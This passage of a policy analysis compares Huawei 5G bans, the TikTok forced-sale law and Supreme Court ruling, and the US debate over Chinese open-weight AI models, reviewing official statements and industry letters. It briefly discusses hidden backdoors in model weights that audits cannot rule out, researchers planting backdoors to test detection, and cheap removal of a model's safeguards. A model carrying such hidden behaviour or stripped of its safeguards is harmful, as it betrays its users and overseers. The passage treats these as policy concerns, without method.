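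The Prague criteria are neutral between countries only in their wording. Ericsson would look much worse under them if it moved its headquarters to Shenzhen and changed nothing else. Still, a government that uses such criteria has to give a reason that could apply to another country, and it can change its mind about a supplier without rewriting the law.

National governments went about it in different ways:

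| Country and date | Rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, December 2019 | At least 50 per cent of 5G base stations must come from countries with which Norway has security cooperation | No operator chose Huawei as its 5G supplier, and neither Huawei nor China complained publicly |
| United Kingdom, January 2020 | Huawei may supply up to 35 per cent of base stations, but nothing in the network's core or near sensitive sites | The American government strongly objected |
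| United Kingdom, July 2020 | Operators must stop buying Huawei 5G equipment and remove what they have by 2027 | China's ambassador warned of "consequences" if Britain treated China as hostile |
| Sweden, October 2020 | Operators may not install new Huawei or ZTE products in the 5G frequencies then up for auction | Huawei lost in court, and China threatened "all necessary measures" |

Norway's rule allowed Huawei to supply up to half of the network. But using two vendors' equipment would probably have been expensive and technically awkward, so the operators chose other suppliers, and the government could attribute that decision to them.

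Britain gave a technical reason for its reversal. American restrictions would force Huawei to find new suppliers for its components, and British security agencies thought this would make its products less secure. Sceptics suspected that political pressure mattered more, since Huawei had already been on the Entity List for eight months when Britain approved the 35 per cent cap. However, the United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei's chips in May 2020, between the two British decisions.

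In a master's thesis, *The role of the securitisation of China in the British Huawei ban*, Hintzen (2023) analysed what American and British politicians said before the reversal and how the government announced it. Hintzen concluded that the securitization of China played a key role, and that ministers described China and Huawei as threatening partly to win support for their new policy. But analysing the language around one ban cannot show that milder language would have led to a different decision, especially since the new chip restrictions arrived in the same months.

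Börje Ekholm, the chief executive of Ericsson, criticised Sweden's ban on Huawei even though Ericsson was Huawei's main competitor, possibly because he feared Chinese retaliation against Ericsson's investments in China. His criticism is some evidence against the theory that such bans exist to protect domestic companies.

Friis and Lysne conclude that the United States mostly failed to persuade Europe to treat China as the overarching threat (macrosecuritization), but had more success with the narrower security claim about 5G (niche securitization). By 2021 Huawei had lost most of the European 5G market, though few governments had banned it by name. France had no ban, but its cybersecurity agency encouraged operators to avoid the company. Portugal's operators decided against it without a government ruling, while Hungary had no plans to exclude it. This pattern fits their conclusion, but operators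 may also have avoided Huawei because American sanctions made it a less reliable supplier, whether or not they believed the security claim. The evidence that naming Huawei brought trouble with China comes mainly from two countries.

European policy has since become stricter. In 2023 the Commission endorsed the concerns about Huawei and ZTE by name, according to the law firm CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*. In January 2026 it proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act with binding rules on high-risk suppliers. The proposal set a 36-month limit for phasing them out, which member states wanted to loosen, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) explains that the draft covers "non-technical" risks, such as the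 likelihood that a foreign government could make a supplier disrupt its service or hide vulnerabilities in its products.

The proposal named no company, as Euronews (2026) noted, but China's trade promotion agency still called it discriminatory, according to the state-run Global Times' *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026). This suggests that leaving out names does not always prevent objections, but it is an imperfect test because the draft also allowed the EU to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. On 3 December, Kitson (2026) reported in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* that member states had dropped that power. Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

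### From base stations to model weights

The House committees' comparison of Chinese AI models with Huawei fits DeepSeek's app quite well, because DeepSeek still runs the service. It fits downloaded model weights less well, and how much less depends on which aspects are compared.

The biggest difference between 5G equipment and open-weight models is in updates. A mobile operator has to keep installing the manufacturer's software, but downloaded weights stay as they are. A customer can keep using the old model while testing its successor, and can correct some faults by fine-tuning the model or filtering its answers. A company that replaces its model every few months to keep up is in a position closer to the operator's, because it has to trust the developer or repeat its tests with each download.

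The British centre had Huawei's source code but could not match it to the program in use. A user of an open-weight model has the exact weights that will run, and can compare checksums (short fingerprints computed from a file) to confirm that the copy tested is the copy in service. But nobody can read trillions of weights line by line, and the training data and training program, the nearest equivalents of source code, are usually secret. As with Huawei's equipment, there may also be no clean copy for comparison if the developer built in a backdoor. Testers can run the model in isolation as often as they like but may never find the trigger, so researchers plant backdoors on purpose to see which tests detect them. This difficulty affects models from every country, as it does network equipment.

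Removing a model is much cheaper than replacing Huawei equipment, which requires buying new hardware and sending crews to install it. Deleting a file costs nothing, though testing a replacement and perhaps repeating the fine-tuning could be expensive for a company that has built many products around one model. But a government could never be sure that it had found every copy. The FCC can count and audit its 126 projects, whereas nobody has a list of every copy of Qwen or every product that contains a derivative.

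5G equipment and self-hosted AI models differ fundamentally in their channel back to the maker. A base station carries other people's communications, so an operator cannot disconnect it without shutting down part of the network. A self-hosted model can run without an internet connection. If its work requires one, the operator decides which connections to allow and can block the rest while still using the model.

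Self-hosting is therefore closer to Friis and Lysne's hypothetical simple technical solution than anything Huawei could offer. But it does not address worries about hidden behaviour in the model or access to the next version.

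## Case history: TikTok and the forced sale

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, offered to keep American users' data on an American company's servers, under the control of American staff. This was closer to self-hosting than anything Huawei could offer, but it did not satisfy American officials. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the app unless ByteDance sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. The president then declined to enforce it for a year, until a sale went through.

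### Orders and device bans

ByteDance bought the lip-syncing app Musical.ly in 2017 and rebranded it as TikTok, which grew to about 170 million American users. Critics feared that Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand over those users' data, and that Beijing could quietly influence which videos they saw. In *The Exception That Persists*, Wang and Lee trace the official response to 2019, when Senators Chuck Schumer and Tom Cotton called the app a "potential counter-intelligence threat" and the Defense Department advised military personnel to remove it from government devices.

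In August 2020 President Trump issued two orders. One prohibited certain transactions with ByteDance under an emergency-powers statute, and the other required the company to sell TikTok's American business. Federal courts blocked the first because it went beyond what the statute allowed. A judge in Pennsylvania remarked that the government's own descriptions of the threat were "phrased in the hypothetical". ByteDance challenged the second order too, and the court put that case on hold while the Biden administration negotiated with the company.

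Biden revoked the first order and told the Commerce Department to assess apps by the risks of their data flows instead of singling out companies. This was a step from threat-based towards risk-based argument, but TikTok was still targeted by name. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had improperly accessed the data of two American journalists. Around the same time Congress barred the app from federal devices, and more than half the states eventually imposed similar bans. A federal judge upheld Texas's ban as a "reasonable restriction" because it affected only state employees. Another judge blocked Montana's statewide TikTok ban.

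### Why American servers were not enough

In 2022 TikTok set up an American subsidiary with more than 2,000 employees to control American users' data on the cloud servers of Oracle, an American company. TikTok says that it and ByteDance spent over $2 billion on the plan, called Project Texas. ByteDance also offered the government a veto over the subsidiary's hires and a "kill switch" for the whole app. It made the offer to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, and says the committee then stopped engaging without explanation.

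The separation was incomplete. Engineers in China regularly updated TikTok's recommendation algorithm, and the American staff had trouble reviewing the changes as they came in. The government later told the courts that ByteDance had refused to stop sending American data to China to train the algorithm.

Wang and Lee put more weight on Chinese law. They compare TikTok's position with a dispute in which the EU's highest court twice struck down data-transfer agreements with the United States because of American surveillance laws. The US government responded by changing its rules and creating a special court for complaints. ByteDance, as a company, could not change Chinese law. Wang and Lee also find that TikTok's privacy practices were no worse than its competitors', but such practices cannot protect data that a government can order the company to hand over.

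A more complete separation than Project Texas achieved could have solved the first problem. It could also have solved much of the second, because ByteDance would have had little to hand over.

TikTok's promotional video for the subsidiary stressed several times that its staff and directors were American citizens. Jang and MehChu, in *Old Scripts, New Platforms*, argue that the campaign against the app revived an old stereotype of Asian people as perpetual foreigners. They trace the stereotype from the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese espionage that ended in 2022 after complaints of racial profiling. This history is a good reason to check security claims about Chinese companies carefully. But it cannot show how much prejudice influenced Congress in 2024, when legislators also had the journalists' case and the text of Chinese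 law to consider.

### What the 2024 statute covers

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (PAFACA), which became law on 24 April 2024, makes it illegal to distribute, maintain or update a "foreign adversary controlled application" in the United States through an app store or a hosting service. The Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps* describes it as a restriction on services that American companies provide. The government cannot use it against individual users. The full text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024), sets a maximum penalty of $5,000 for each user who had access because of the violation. For all 170 million TikTok users, the maximum would be $850 billion.

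An app can fall under the Act in two ways:

1. **By name.** The Act covers any website or app operated by ByteDance, TikTok or certain related companies.
2. **By designation.** The president can add an app if its operator is a "covered company" under a foreign adversary's control and the app poses a significant threat to national security. The president must first give public notice and report to Congress.

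A covered company runs a website or app that has more than a million monthly users and lets them create accounts and post content for others to see. Sites mainly for product, business or travel reviews are exempt. Being based in a listed country, such as China, is enough for a company to count as controlled by a foreign adversary. A company also counts if people or companies from such a country own at least 20 per cent of it or direct it.

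The owner can avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", a sale that ends the adversary's control of the app. The president must also find that the sale rules out any continuing operational relationship, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. The Act gave ByteDance 270 days to sell, and the president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was well under way.

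In securitization theory, the forced-sale law counts as an extraordinary measure. Congress named one company, replaced that company's negotiations over safeguards with an ultimatum, and did not require anyone to show that harm had occurred. It also sent all legal challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, so no trial court established the facts first.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

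TikTok, ByteDance and a group of video creators argued that the Act violated the First Amendment right to free speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected their challenge in December 2024. The court assumed that strict scrutiny applied, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and held that the Act met that standard.

On 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, all nine justices agreed that the Act could stand. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) got there by an easier route:

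1. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* notes that it left this question undecided, while accepting that an effective ban would burden users' speech.
2. It found the Act content-neutral, because keeping personal data from China has nothing to do with what people say on TikTok. The Act therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. This requires an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
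3. It found that interest in the amount of data TikTok could collect, which included details of people in its users' contact lists who had never joined, and in China's power to demand data from companies.
4. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to make such a demand because it had better ways to get the information. The Court replied that judges owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress". The government needed only a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had never used TikTok in this way.
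5. It held that the ban was not too broad, because ByteDance could end it by selling. The government did not have to choose the remedy that restricted speech least.

The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what TikTok showed people. The Court did not decide whether this could justify the Act, because it concluded that Congress would have passed it over data collection alone. In a separate opinion agreeing with the outcome, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" and that he was glad the Court had not endorsed the manipulation argument.

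### Prediction without proof of harm

The best case for deferring to Congress is that intelligence services hide what they take, so proof may come only after the data is gone and the government cannot get it back. Congress can hold classified briefings, whereas judges cannot run their own investigations. Voters can also remove members of Congress whose judgment they distrust. Before the ruling, the law professor Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *Five More Observations on the TikTok Bill and the First Amendment* that the privacy concern was substantial and that the national security setting would help the government.

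Wang and Lee worry about how little the government had to prove. The Court cited China's long effort to collect data on Americans, but this was evidence about China in general. They also see a paradox in the finding that the Act is content neutral. If the danger is Chinese influence over what Americans watch, the Act is about content and should face strict scrutiny. If the danger is only data collection, Congress's decision to single out TikTok is harder to explain, because other companies collect similar data.

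Wang and Lee trace this reasoning back to Huawei. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's power to deny subsidies for equipment from companies it considered security threats, accepting a rule based on the company rather than on the risk of each product. In their account, the Supreme Court then extended this deference from hardware to a speech platform. Banning TikTok also removes cooking lessons and pet videos that no foreign government had any part in making, whereas a phone company can replace a Huawei router without changing what its customers say to each other.

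Wang and Lee do not think judges should stop deferring altogether. They accept that a recommendation algorithm may be more dangerous than the communist propaganda that arrived by post during the Cold War, and they want courts to develop standard criteria for judging claims about such dangers.

The Court did not require proof of harm, but the government did have evidence about TikTok itself. The record showed what the app collected and that ByteDance had refused to stop sending data to China. The Court deferred to the government mainly on whether China would use the access it could demand. Its answer to the complaint that the law singled out TikTok was weaker. It said that Congress may address one part of a problem at a time, which is good law but does not show that the rest of the problem is smaller.

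### From data to the information environment

There was no single moment when a leader declared TikTok a threat, though securitization researchers often look for one. Řezníček (2026) analysed executive orders, congressional hearings, intelligence assessments and legislation from 2019 to 2024 in a Czech master's thesis, *Bezpečnostní a politická analýza aplikace TikTok v kontextu USA*. He describes a slow build-up in three phases, which he compares to sediment. The first Trump administration created the framework, and the Biden administration took it over and made it more permanent.

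Officials first talked mostly about protecting personal data, then increasingly about protecting elections and the information environment. Řezníček calls what they eventually sought to protect "cognitive sovereignty", roughly a society's ability to form its opinions without foreign manipulation. He thinks this shift was essential because it let politicians pass a law against a very popular app.

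The court cases fit the idea of a slow build-up. In 2020 a judge complained that the threat was hypothetical, but in 2025 the Supreme Court accepted the government's prediction of a threat. By then the government could cite an Act of Congress and years of negotiations, but it still had no public proof that China had used TikTok to spy on Americans.

The claim that the shift away from data was essential has less support. The Supreme Court found that the House report on the bill "focuses overwhelmingly" on data collection. Perhaps the fear of manipulation won votes while the government's lawyers preferred the data argument, which was easier to defend in court. Hearings and reports cannot show which argument persuaded individual legislators.

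### A year without enforcement

TikTok blocked American users just before the deadline of 19 January 2025 and restored service within a day. The incoming Trump administration had reportedly assured the companies supporting the app that it would not punish them. On 20 January Trump suspended enforcement for 75 days. He extended the suspension to 16 December through three more orders, although the Act allowed only one extension and he never made the certifications it required.

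Attorney General Pam Bondi told Google that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's national security and foreign affairs duties. The administration was therefore citing national security as a reason not to enforce a national security law. In August the White House opened a TikTok account.

In September 2025 Trump approved the outline of a sale to a new, mostly American-owned joint venture. ByteDance would keep less than 20 per cent, just under the Act's threshold for control. An American company would store sensitive user data. The venture would take over the algorithm, which had to be retrained and checked under the supervision of "trusted security partners". The deal closed in January 2026.

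According to Wang and Lee, the joint venture was built on the data security system TikTok had developed for Project Texas. It differed from Project Texas mainly in who owned the company and who was meant to control the algorithm, though the September order left some doubt about who would control it. Jang and MehChu add that keeping the data in the United States makes it easier for American immigration authorities to use it for surveillance.

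Whether the securitization succeeded depends partly on which audience's acceptance mattered. Congress and the courts had the power to approve the measure, and they gave the government an authority it lacked in 2020. The House backed the proposal by 352 votes to 65, and the Senate passed it as part of a larger bill by 79 to 18. The threat of a ban probably also helped force the sale, which ByteDance had called impossible.

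President Trump, who first tried to ban the app in 2020, later acted as if the danger could wait. This suggests that the app's popularity and relations with China mattered more to his administration than acting quickly. It doesn't prove there was no danger, since data collection can do damage gradually and Congress itself had allowed 270 days for a sale. Bondi's letter referred to continuing negotiations with China, which fits the general rivalry explanation, in which governments use restrictions as bargaining chips. On the scale Karyotis and colleagues propose, the case seems to be a "conflicted success".

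### Does the precedent reach model weights?

Two weeks after the ruling, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, argued that the case for a ban seemed even stronger for DeepSeek because people ask AI apps about everything, including matters they would normally discuss only with a lawyer. It also argued that DeepSeek's users had a weaker free-speech claim than people who make videos for TikTok. These arguments concern DeepSeek's app and do not easily apply to a downloaded model.

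The newsletter writer pamannai, in *Can Deepseek Be Banned in the US*, thinks PAFACA could reach DeepSeek's website and app, though it would not stop other companies from building products on the model. But even the app may not qualify, because a covered company must let users post content that other users can see, and chatbot conversations are usually private. A feature for sharing conversations might be enough to bring it under the Act. A chatbot run by ByteDance would be easier to ban, because the Act covers ByteDance's apps by name.

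Downloaded weights fit the Act even less well. They are neither a website nor an app, and the Chinese developer does not operate them once someone else has a copy. If the president designated DeepSeek's app, officials might try to use the Act's ban on distributing an application's source code, which it defines broadly enough to include "functional content". They could argue that the weights behind the app were part of its source code and that Hugging Face was breaking the law by offering them. But the Act covers source code only as part of providing access to the banned app or maintaining or updating it, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model without access to DeepSeek's service. No court appears to have ruled on this, and a new statute would be a much safer basis for a ban.

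It is also unclear what a forced sale would achieve. DeepSeek could sell its American app business or the rights to a model, but neither sale would change the copies people already had. Self-hosting already provides most of what Congress wanted from the TikTok sale. New ownership also does not remove hidden behaviour, and the September order required the joint venture to retrain TikTok's algorithm as well as take it over. For an open-weight model, the nearest equivalent to retraining would be to test it and perhaps fine-tune it, which an American company can do without buying anything from the developer.

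Courts have not settled whether model weights are protected speech. A Chinese developer would have little chance of winning that claim itself, because the Supreme Court repeated in the TikTok case that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. *Bigger than TikTok* argues that courts still lack a consistent approach to foreign-controlled entities that speak inside the United States. Americans who publish, adapt or download the weights have a stronger claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda only to people who asked for it.

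The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but allowed restrictions aimed at what it does when it runs. Weights are harder to defend as speech because nobody writes them line by line and hardly anyone can read them. Still, researchers publish and study them, and developers choose the training that shapes a model's answers. A court could reasonably protect the publication of weights while allowing limits on their use in places such as power stations. Governments would probably have the most freedom to restrict weights on their own computers, as in Texas.

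The reason for a ban would matter as much as the status of the weights. The Supreme Court upheld PAFACA because TikTok collected data that China could demand, and it emphasised the "inherent narrowness" of its ruling. A self-hosted model gives its developer no such data, so the government would need another reason. A ban based on pro-Beijing answers would target content and would probably face strict scrutiny. A ban based on fear of backdoors would be easier to defend, because it would concern what the model does rather than the opinions in its answers. Judges might again defer to a prediction by Congress, but they would still expect substantial evidence behind it.

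## Analysis of texts: what was said about Chinese open-weight models

A court reviewing a ban on downloadable weights would want to know the government's reason for it. American officials have given several reasons since January 2025, and companies and the Chinese government have responded. The wording of these statements can show what each speaker wanted to protect and how much of the argument depended on the developer being Chinese, but not whether a model is dangerous.

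### Counting words about AI

The closest published study is *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025). They chose 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "threat", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code occurred and how often two codes occurred together.

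"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 occurrences, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only 7 times, a ratio of more than nine to one. Chance alone would give a ratio of about three to one, since "risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall. "Adversary" occurred with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. Writers who described AI as a risk tended to discuss rules, while those who discussed its military uses were more likely to mention an adversary.

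Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that threat-based and risk-based arguments coexist in American government. Their main example of a risk-based text is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in which "regulation" made up 20.32 per cent of codings and "militarization" 1.60 per cent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34 per cent and "militarization" 10.67 per cent, and the commission mentioned China 696 times. Two of the 25 texts made neither argument and belonged to ordinary politics. Most of the scientists' statements presented AI as a danger to all of humanity, a form of macrosecuritization that involves no national enemy.

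The study suggests that a speaker's institution explains much of the difference, because defence bodies look for threats and rule-making departments look for risks. Most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term, but there were too few texts to tell whether the president also mattered. The study favours risk-based arguments as a basis for policy. An organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks employed both authors and funded the study.

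The study covers only twenty-five texts, which the researchers chose themselves. They report no check on whether a second person would have assigned the same codes. Long documents contribute more to the totals than short ones, so a single report can shift the results. A larger limitation for understanding the debate over Chinese open-weight models is that the study covers AI in general, and all its texts date from before 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Its categories are useful for reading later statements, but its counts don't apply to them.

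### From "No" to an accusation of theft

In early 2025 a reporter asked President Trump whether DeepSeek was a national security threat. He answered "No" and called it "a very good development, not a bad development", because AI would cost less than people expected. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, saw the reply as one of several signs that the new administration might put economic competition ahead of security. It wondered whether Trump could restrain Congress, where both parties tended to put security first.

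A president is among the people best placed to make a securitizing move, but Trump declined to make one. His answer also fits poorly with the suggestion that his administrations favour threat-based language. However, he was making an economic judgment and did not say which risks he had considered.

The House Select Committee on China took the opposite view in a report on DeepSeek the same year. It made four findings:

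1. DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through systems connected to a company that the American government had designated as a Chinese military company.
2. DeepSeek secretly shaped its answers to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law required.
3. DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to copy American models.
4. It appeared to run on advanced Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that the United States did not allow companies to export to China.

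If DeepSeek were an American company, the first two findings would be much weaker, because they depend on Chinese law and a link to the Chinese military. The third would still apply, but the fourth would not, since an American company may buy the same chips. Only the second finding describes something a person could encounter when running the downloaded model. The first concerns DeepSeek's own service, and the last two concern how the company made and ran its models.

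The White House took up the third finding in a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026. In it, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of extracting the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios accepted that the copies did not fully match the originals but complained that the copiers could sell them for less and strip out their safety protections.

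Some of the evidence came from American AI companies. A week earlier, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, had told the Select Committee that OpenAI had reported signs of unlawful distillation by several large Chinese developers and some university laboratories. OpenAI would benefit from action against these competitors, but it can see its own traffic, which outsiders cannot. Mahmood (2026) added that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is some evidence of distillation, but V3 could also have learned to do this from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

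On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company by name. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," he wrote on X, as Chiacu reported for Reuters. Fable was then among Anthropic's most advanced models. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *White House* (Stan, 2026) explains that the United States bars Nvidia from selling these chips to Chinese firms.

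Kratsios wanted to protect American companies' technology and American research. He did not say that K3 was dangerous to use, and in the same post he wrote that the United States strongly supports open-weight models. The post therefore presents Moonshot, not K3, as the danger. According to Axios, this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting the models that American businesses use. The post uses the language of theft, which courts and regulators handle routinely, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on television the day before.

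Kratsios gave little public evidence, and CyberScoop noted that details were missing. The Chinese-language news site 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026) collected objections about the timing, since K3 appeared on 16 July, only 15 days after public access to Fable resumed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI said nobody could train a model of K3's quality in that time through distillation alone, and Moonshot employees joked that they must have set a world record. However, Moonshot could also have collected answers from Fable before the shutdown in June, when, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models after the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to them. The timing is therefore good evidence against the claim that distillation explains most of K3's ability, but weaker evidence against the narrower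 charge that Moonshot did some distillation.

### Dependence and the Huawei precedent

A week after Kratsios's post, Senator Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. He asked for a government-wide ban on contractors using Chinese models. The Defense Department already barred its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek. In 2019, Cotton had called TikTok a potential counter-intelligence threat.

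Cotton (2026) argued that Chinese weights might contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances". The board overseeing Huawei's British evaluation centre used almost the same words in 2018. The same objection applies, because an audit that cannot clear a Chinese model cannot clear an American one either. Cotton was most specific about military software, because defence contractors use Cursor, a coding tool whose agent is built on a Kimi model.

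In the letter, Cotton also objected to American dependence on Chinese models but hoped that foreign customers would build on American ones, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". This is a reasonable aim for an American senator, but it gives a Brazilian or French official reason to worry about both countries' models. Cotton openly wanted the contractor ban to create demand for American alternatives, so protecting domestic producers was part of the plan.

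The longest statement of the case is the report that the chairmen of the two House committees published in November 2026. Their foreword begins, "The United States has seen this movie before." They describe a foreign product that enters the market at a price Americans cannot match and works well enough to spread. By the time Washington understands the danger, they say, removing the product takes years and costs billions.

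The chairmen apply this account to Huawei, ZTE and DJI. DJI, a Chinese manufacturer, sold cheap drones to police departments, farmers and power line operators before the government restricted new foreign-made drones and components in December 2025. The chairmen say the same pattern is emerging in AI and that "this time the stakes are even higher".

The passage follows the pattern that securitization theory expects of a successful move. Model weights lack a history of their own, so the passage draws on precedents. Readers who already accept that Huawei was a mistake need only accept that Chinese models are similar.

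The precedents show only that late removal is expensive, which is a good reason to decide early. The opening of the foreword does not describe any harm that Huawei, ZTE or DJI equipment did to Americans. It treats Congress's eventual action on the warnings as if it showed the warnings were right, but a later ban is evidence of what the government came to believe. The warnings may well have been right, and espionage often leaves no public trace.

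The cost comparison is also weaker than it sounds. Smalley reports the committees' warning that removing Chinese models could take years and cost taxpayers billions, but according to the foreword itself, replacing derivatives "can take months of work". *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that DoorDash, one of the companies under investigation, estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system would take six months. The chairmen make a stronger point when they say that a renamed derivative is harder to find than an antenna.

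Most of the report's other arguments do not rely on precedent. The foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee published with the full report, cites Chinese sources on Beijing's intentions. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These sources are better evidence than analogies with drones, because they concern AI and come from China. Still, it is not unusual for a government to seek influence through its exports, and Cotton's letter recommends that the United States do much the same.

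The chairmen also warn about hacking. An American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. The chairmen say that only five months earlier, Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release. A user can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. None of this depends on Zhipu being Chinese, although the chairmen mention that it is on the Entity List.

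The committees conceded that users' data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs a Chinese model on American servers. Officials who saw the models as a niche threat might have worried less after this finding, but the committees kept their conclusion and based it on dependence, hacking and hidden behaviour instead. This may mean that they regarded China itself as the threat, or that they had several separate concerns and easing one did not remove the others.

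Their language at the start of the investigation points somewhat more towards the first explanation. In April, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) already claimed that the two companies' use of "Chinese Communist AI models" threatened critical infrastructure. But investigators often begin with a suspicion, and this report has a classified annex that the public cannot judge.

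The foreword's tone is threat-based, since it describes an adversary with a plan. But most of the report's recommendations are for lasting precautions, such as finding out which models companies use, so much of the report would fall under risk if classified by what it recommends.

### What each speaker wanted to protect

The table separates the main claims, because one text often contains some that depend on China and others that do not.

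| Text | What needs protection | Does the claim need a Chinese developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, early 2025 | Nothing; he denied a threat and welcomed lower costs | Not applicable |
| House Select Committee on China, 2025 | User data | Yes. The claim rests on Chinese law and a link to the Chinese military |
| House Select Committee on China, 2025 | Answers free of state propaganda | Yes, in the form the committee gave it |
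| Kratsios, July 2026 | Intellectual property | No. Covert distillation breaks the same terms of service whoever does it |
| Kratsios, July 2026 | The American lead, through limits on chip exports | Yes. An American company could legally buy the chips |
| Cotton, July 2026 | The supply chain for military software | Partly. Any maker could hide a backdoor, but the suspected motive is Chinese |
| Cotton, July 2026 | The American lead in AI | Yes |
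| House chairmen, November 2026 | Supply chains, from dependence | Partly. Any supplier can change its terms, but the chairmen allege a state strategy |
| House chairmen, November 2026 | Cyber defence | No. An attacker can use capable weights from any country |

Official attention appears to have moved from data in 2025 to theft in the summer of 2026, and then to dependence and hacking by November. TikTok's opponents also changed their emphasis over time. One possible explanation is that officials were looking for whichever argument would work. Another is that they were responding to changes in the facts, since more companies hosted the models themselves, which weakened the data argument, and the models became much better at hacking. A handful of prominent statements is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

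CNAS made the argument from origin more directly than any of the officials, and it specified which fact about China it thought mattered. Its June 2026 report on Chinese AI says the most significant risks are "products of the political system" behind the models, because the party-state tolerates no independent centres of power.

### Startups, chipmakers and Meta

On 22 July, a week before Cotton's letter, nearly 200 startups and other companies sent Lutnick, Trump and Kratsios a very different one through the newly formed Little Tech Association. The signatories included Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and the privacy company Proton. Constantin (2026) reports in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* that they asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban.

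They argued that a ban would not stop the models from spreading abroad and would only weaken American startups. Foreign competitors would keep using the cheap models while Americans paid a "tax on intelligence", the letter's phrase as quoted in ITHome's *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026). The association asked for continued access to Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and to Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published.

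Its members had an obvious stake. Suhail Doshi, whose company Particle belongs to the association, said that hundreds of companies would collapse at once and that Anthropic would benefit because everyone would have to buy its services. Founders are well placed to know their own costs, but not how many companies would fail. Their letter discussed what a ban would cost, not whether the models carry hidden dangers, though in calling for safeguards they did accept that some worries are legitimate. Harry Godfrey, the association's director, told reporters that officials should use a scalpel and not a sledgehammer.

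Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a joint statement, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first version had 25 signatories, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. The signatories make four main points:

- Open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices for every task.
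- They increase competition among developers, and among companies selling chips, cloud services and applications.
- Customers keep control of their data and avoid becoming locked in to one supplier.
- Outsiders can examine open models and find their weaknesses, whereas a few closed models would leave everyone exposed to the same failures.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They take almost the same position as Kratsios on distillation, defending the technique while asking for targeted legal remedies against unlawful extraction.

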